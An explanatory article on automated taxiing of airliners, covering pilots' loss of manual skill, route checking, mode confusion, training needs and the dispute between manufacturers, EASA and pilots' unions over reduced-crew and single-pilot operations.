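*Flying the Needles* (2016) concluded that automation erodes pilots' fine-motor flying skills. The study examined whether long-haul crews, who make only a few flights a month and rely heavily on automation, lose manual skill through lack of practice. It tested 126 randomly selected airline pilots, in four groups, on an instrument approach flown by hand using raw data.

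The two results may be compatible. A pilot's skills can be "mostly intact" by the standard of safe flying even if the pilot flies measurably less precisely than one who practises more. A sample of 126 pilots is also much more likely than one of 16 to reveal a modest loss of skill. Neither experiment followed the same pilots over the years, so neither measured a decline directly. Some of the pilots who struggled to navigate without a map may never have been good at it.

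In a 1998 Australian survey cited by the Flight Safety Foundation, 43% of pilots said their manual flying skills had declined after they moved to more automated aircraft. Self-reports are a weak measure of skill, but these show that the concern about skill loss comes from pilots' experience as well as psychologists' theories.

EASA has commissioned more recent research on reducing the number of pilots. One resulting report, *Report on the Preliminary Safety Risk Identification for SiPOs* (Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck, 2025), lists loss of manual skill among the possible effects of further automation. This finding is based on earlier literature, so it does not settle the disagreement about how much skill pilots lose.

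### What might fade on the ground

These experiments measured flying skill, not taxiing skill. Lost taxiing skill would be difficult to measure directly today because almost every airline captain still taxis by hand several times a week.

Researchers could study some first officers as a substitute for captains who have let software do their taxiing. Where an airline lets only captains taxi, a first officer may go years without using the tiller, then have to learn or relearn it on promotion. Researchers could test these pilots before and after command training to see how quickly they become proficient. Their experience would still differ from that of a captain who was once good at taxiing and then let software do it.

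On Casner's evidence, pilots should retain their steering skills fairly well. A captain who has made thousands of turns will probably remember roughly when to begin one so that the main wheels stay on the pavement. Fine control may deteriorate first, as *Flying the Needles* and Bainbridge would both suggest, and passengers would notice the loss as jerky braking. This is a minor problem on a dry, wide taxiway but more serious on ice or near a parked aircraft.

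The mental work of taxiing is a bigger concern. Following a route by signs and a chart resembles the task that gave Casner's pilots trouble when they had to work without the map. It also matters more for safety than smooth braking, because a crew that loses track of its position can enter a runway by mistake. Pilots already account for more than half of US runway incursions, even with plenty of practice at taxiing.

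A moving map that keeps working when the automatic steering fails would reduce this risk considerably. But if the steering has failed because the aircraft can no longer determine its position, the map is likely to be wrong too. Pilots would then need to navigate by signs and a chart at short notice, the skill they would have practised least.

### Checking the route

Before an automated taxi begins, the pilot has to compare the machine's route with the controller's clearance. Suppose the controller tells the crew to taxi to runway 27 by taxiways A and C and hold short of runway 18, but the software misses the instruction to hold short. The map then shows the correct turns, and only a pilot who listened to the clearance would know that a stop is missing.

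Looking at the map first makes such an error harder to catch, because a plausible route can influence what the pilot remembers hearing. It is safer for one pilot to write down the clearance before the software displays anything, as the first officer does now. This saves little work. Bainbridge describes an earlier experiment in which computer help made performance worse, because operators still made the decisions themselves and then had to check the computer's too. The extra work is still worthwhile when the route crosses a runway.

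A person checking an automated aircraft's route also needs some familiarity with the airport, or at least time to study the chart, because an odd route is hard to recognise at an airport they have never seen. The aircraft may not need that familiarity if it has a good map. Joby Aviation says its Caravan coped with Phoenix Deer Valley, one of the busiest US airports for private flying, without prior familiarity with the airport.

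### Knowing which mode is active

An automated taxi system might steer while the pilot controls the speed, control both steering and speed, or only brake for obstacles. Pressing the brake pedals may disconnect all, some or none of these functions. The danger is that a task could go undone because the pilot wrongly assumes the software is handling it. At Darmstadt, one pilot hesitated to brake because braking was automated in that run, although the pedals worked throughout.

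Designers can make this easier by having any pilot input disconnect all the automation, with a distinctive sound. But a light touch on the pedals would then also switch off the automatic steering, possibly in the middle of a turn. Full disconnection would still be simpler to explain than partial disconnection, and several Darmstadt pilots disliked sharing control.

A spoken handover helps when there is time for one. In EASA's research on long flights, described below, simulator crews reported difficulty working as a team again after an emergency interrupted one pilot's rest. The experiment did not include a procedure for briefing the returning pilot. On the ground, the briefing could cover only the aircraft's position, its next stop and the reason for the takeover, but a crew that has not rehearsed it may leave out the most important item.

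### Deciding when to stop

On most taxiways, a pilot who is unsure should stop the aircraft and then find out what is wrong, but a pilot halfway across a runway should usually keep going until the tail is clear of the runway. Pilots may not have time to reason this through, so they would need to practise both responses until they become automatic. Bainbridge calls this "buying time" with overlearned actions, and warns that it requires frequent practice on a realistic simulator and a good understanding of how the system can fail.

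Automation can also hide the signs that something is going wrong. If a brake begins to drag on the left side, the aircraft pulls to the left. A pilot steering by hand would notice having to apply more and more right tiller. Automatic steering would make the correction itself, and everything would look normal until the steering reached its limit or the brake overheated. Bainbridge recommends that automatic systems monitor such trends and fail in an obvious way. A taxi system could, for example, display how much steering correction it is applying to hold the line and alert the crew when the amount becomes unusual.

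### Taxiing by hand in bad weather

Snow, fog and heavy rain may cause the software to hand control back to the pilots. They also make manual taxiing more difficult, so pilots would do the hardest taxis with little recent practice. An airline could avoid some of these taxis by asking for a tug or a guide vehicle, but a snowstorm affects every aircraft at the airport, and there may not be enough of these vehicles for all of them.

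A practical safeguard would be to link the weather limits to recent practice. Captains could continue in poor visibility only if they had taxied by hand several times in the past month. Otherwise, they would wait or accept a tow. The delays would probably cost airlines more than keeping their captains in practice.

### Practice and training

US airline pilots must have made at least three takeoffs and landings in the previous 90 days. The rule does not need to count taxis because pilots on real flights today almost always take part in taxiing. With automated taxiing, a captain could meet the takeoff and landing requirement for years without taxiing manually. Regulators would then have to decide whether to add a taxi requirement. EASA's slides on AI oversight already treat loss of skill as a risk to assess, but they do not specify how many manual taxis pilots should make.

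Bainbridge's simplest remedy is to let people operate the process by hand for a short time in every shift. A captain who works 180 days a year and taxis by hand once each day would do 180 manual taxis, more than a fifth of the 800 in the earlier example. This seems ample, and it would cost the airline almost nothing. It would affect the airport more if the airport's planning software relied on precise speed profiles, because the software would have to leave wider gaps around every aircraft whose captain was practising.

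Daily practice on ordinary taxiways would not prepare pilots for a failure on a runway in fog, but simulators can. Bainbridge points out that a primitive simulator is adequate for learning a process's basic behaviour, while learning to react quickly and accurately requires a realistic one. Pilots could therefore learn the system's modes and route checks on a tablet, but should practise sudden takeovers in a full cockpit simulator. Pilots cannot rehearse faults that no one has foreseen, so instructors should also teach general strategies and include unexpected events in training.

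Proposals for long flights with one pilot at the controls give some idea of what regulators may ask for. Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025), in *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, expect pilots to need special training before they may take part, starting with a small number who meet specific criteria. They also expect changes to the regular checks for all airline pilots and to the basic licence course for airline crews. They consider existing simulators good enough to teach the handovers and emergency procedures. The cost would be small compared with what airlines already spend on training.

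Teamwork training would also need attention. EASA proposed in 2014 that pilots flying complex aircraft alone should have at least 8 hours of initial training in subjects such as workload, decision-making and surprise, compared with 24 hours for pilots in a crew. Part of the difference is that a lone pilot has no colleague to coordinate with. But a pilot who supervises software has to work with it instead, and learning when to doubt it may take longer than the shorter course allows.

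### The proposal for one pilot during cruise

Automated taxiing is also part of a wider dispute over how many pilots an airliner needs. Aircraft manufacturers have proposed "extended minimum-crew operations", in which one pilot would fly alone during cruise while the other sleeps, and both would be at the controls for takeoff and landing. EASA separately considered single-pilot operations, with only one pilot aboard, as a possible later step.

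The manufacturers argue that cockpit automation is already advanced enough for one pilot to manage long stretches of cruise, with additions that could include help from the ground, displays that reduce workload, and equipment that detects when a pilot is incapacitated. The autopilot would have to be working, with no serious failures and no bad weather expected. The manufacturers want to reduce the number of pilots on long-haul flights, which carry extra crew so that everyone can rest.

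Rutten, Zon and Roelen studied this idea for EASA using surveys, interviews, earlier literature and experiments in A320 and A350 simulators. They concluded that the manufacturers' concept could not currently be shown to be as safe as flying with two pilots at the controls.

A pilot who has just woken up may think less clearly for up to 35 minutes. The proposed procedure keeps that pilot out of decisions for a fixed time, but most participants in one simulator experiment had difficulty following it, and several thought it unrealistic in an emergency. Many captains would want to take part immediately. The other pilot would also be alone at the controls for two to two and a half hours, slightly longer than healthy pilots usually go between toilet visits.

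Incapacitation is a more serious problem. An earlier simulation suggested that a second pilot takes about 90 seconds on average to notice it. Rutten and colleagues found that existing sensors detect it less reliably than another pilot does, especially when the signs are subtle. They also found no good substitute for cross-checking, in which each pilot checks what the other does. A pilot checking their own work may miss an error because of the same misunderstanding that caused it.

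The study shows that the case for the manufacturers' new systems is incomplete. It does not show that the systems would fail, because the manufacturers had not given the researchers details of them. EASA drew a similar conclusion and now wants proof that new cockpit technology is beneficial in aircraft with two pilots before it considers smaller crews. Goytia (2025), in *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030*, reported that the agency had moved its decision from 2027 to 2030.

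Rutten and colleagues also expect new costs for equipment and training but little saving unless regulators let pilots work longer duty periods, and they found no sign of plans to allow this. These findings are hard to reconcile with the aim of carrying fewer pilots. The manufacturers may expect the rules to change, or they may see the concept mainly as a step towards single-pilot airliners.

### The pilots' unions

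Pilots' unions oppose both versions. IFALPA's *Reduced Crew Operations* attributes the industry's safety record to having at least two qualified, well-rested pilots on the flight deck in all phases of flight. *Multiplying Engagement* (2026), from the US-based Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), similarly describes the second pilot as a source of redundancy and shared judgement, and accuses manufacturers of removing a safety net for profit. The unions launched a joint campaign, "Safety Starts with 2", in March 2023.

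By late 2025, the push for reduced-crew flights had stalled, according to ALPA's president, Jason Ambrosi. In ALPA's *RCO Update* (2025), he recalled talk of an A350 flying with a reduced crew by 2026. Union pressure may have contributed to the delay, but the gaps that EASA's researchers found would have been a good reason for it even without that pressure.

The International Transport Workers' Federation joined the campaign in December 2026. According to its *Aviation workers unite to keep two pilots on every flight*, the federation was acting on a 2024 resolution by unions representing nearly 16.5 million transport workers. Bilal Malkawi, its director for civil aviation, said workers were not against new technology, but that AI should support a two-pilot crew, not replace it.

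The unions' main safety argument is consistent with the independent research, although the unions have an interest in keeping jobs, as manufacturers have in selling aircraft. Ambrosi says two pilots check each other's work, share the load when something goes wrong and can take over from each other. Accident records from flights with a single pilot support the last point. Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck cite US data from 1980 to 1989 in which 51 pilots became incapacitated on scheduled airline flights, and the other pilot recovered the aircraft every time. Charter and similar flights had 32 such cases and 32 deaths, all on flights with one pilot. The charter aircraft were probably smaller and less automated, so the comparison exaggerates the risk for a modern airliner, but the second pilot's contribution is clear.

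Less severe problems are much more common. In a survey for EASA's project, pilots reported noticing subtle incapacitation in a colleague about twice per 1,000 flight hours, or more than once a year for someone who flies 800 hours annually. The survey did not define the term, and many answers probably describe tiredness. Even so, a second pilot can notice when a colleague is too tired to hear a clearance properly, which is useful on a taxiway as well as in the air.

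Comoglio (2026), in *FAA Rescinds Single-Pilot Exemption for Cessna Citation 500*, reports that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) recently ended a 40-year-old exemption allowing one pilot to fly certain business jets. The change affects about 1,250 aircraft. These jets are much smaller than an A350, and the decision does not settle the question of crew size for airliners.

### What ground workload has to do with crew size

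The proposal for one pilot during cruise has almost nothing to do with taxiing. Manufacturers chose cruise because little normally happens then. Both pilots would be awake and in their seats long before the aircraft reached a taxiway.

Ground workload would be a serious obstacle to operating airliners with a single pilot. European certification rules require manufacturers to show that the minimum crew can manage the work safely. Rutten and colleagues explain that a lone pilot would have to handle navigation, communication, collision avoidance, the aircraft's systems and command decisions in every phase of flight. Taxiing involves most of these tasks at once. One person could do both pilots' jobs at a quiet airport, as pilots of small aircraft do every day, but it would be much harder in an airliner with a 65-metre wingspan at Charles de Gaulle.

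Automated taxiing could remove much of that obstacle. The aircraft would also have to stay safe if the lone pilot became ill. In 90 seconds, the average time a colleague takes to notice incapacitation, an aircraft taxiing at 10 knots covers about 460 metres and could cross a runway. Software that steers, avoids obstacles and stops before runways would prevent most of the danger, even if nobody noticed the illness for several minutes.

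Another proposal is to have one operator on the ground help several lone pilots when they need it. This would be difficult to rely on during taxiing because many pilots might need help at once, as with remotely supervised aircraft. An airline would need enough operators for the busiest half-hour, which would reduce the saving from removing first officers.

Rutten and colleagues note that automated taxiing is still being researched for two-pilot cockpits. If it enters service there first, as EASA's policy implies, its use will provide the operating experience that a manufacturer would later need to argue for single-pilot cockpits. ALPA says it will oppose any concept that "nudges design and procedures" towards smaller crews while safety and accountability gaps remain. It might not oppose a system that only helps two pilots to taxi, but it would have reason to ask what the manufacturer intends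 to do with the data.
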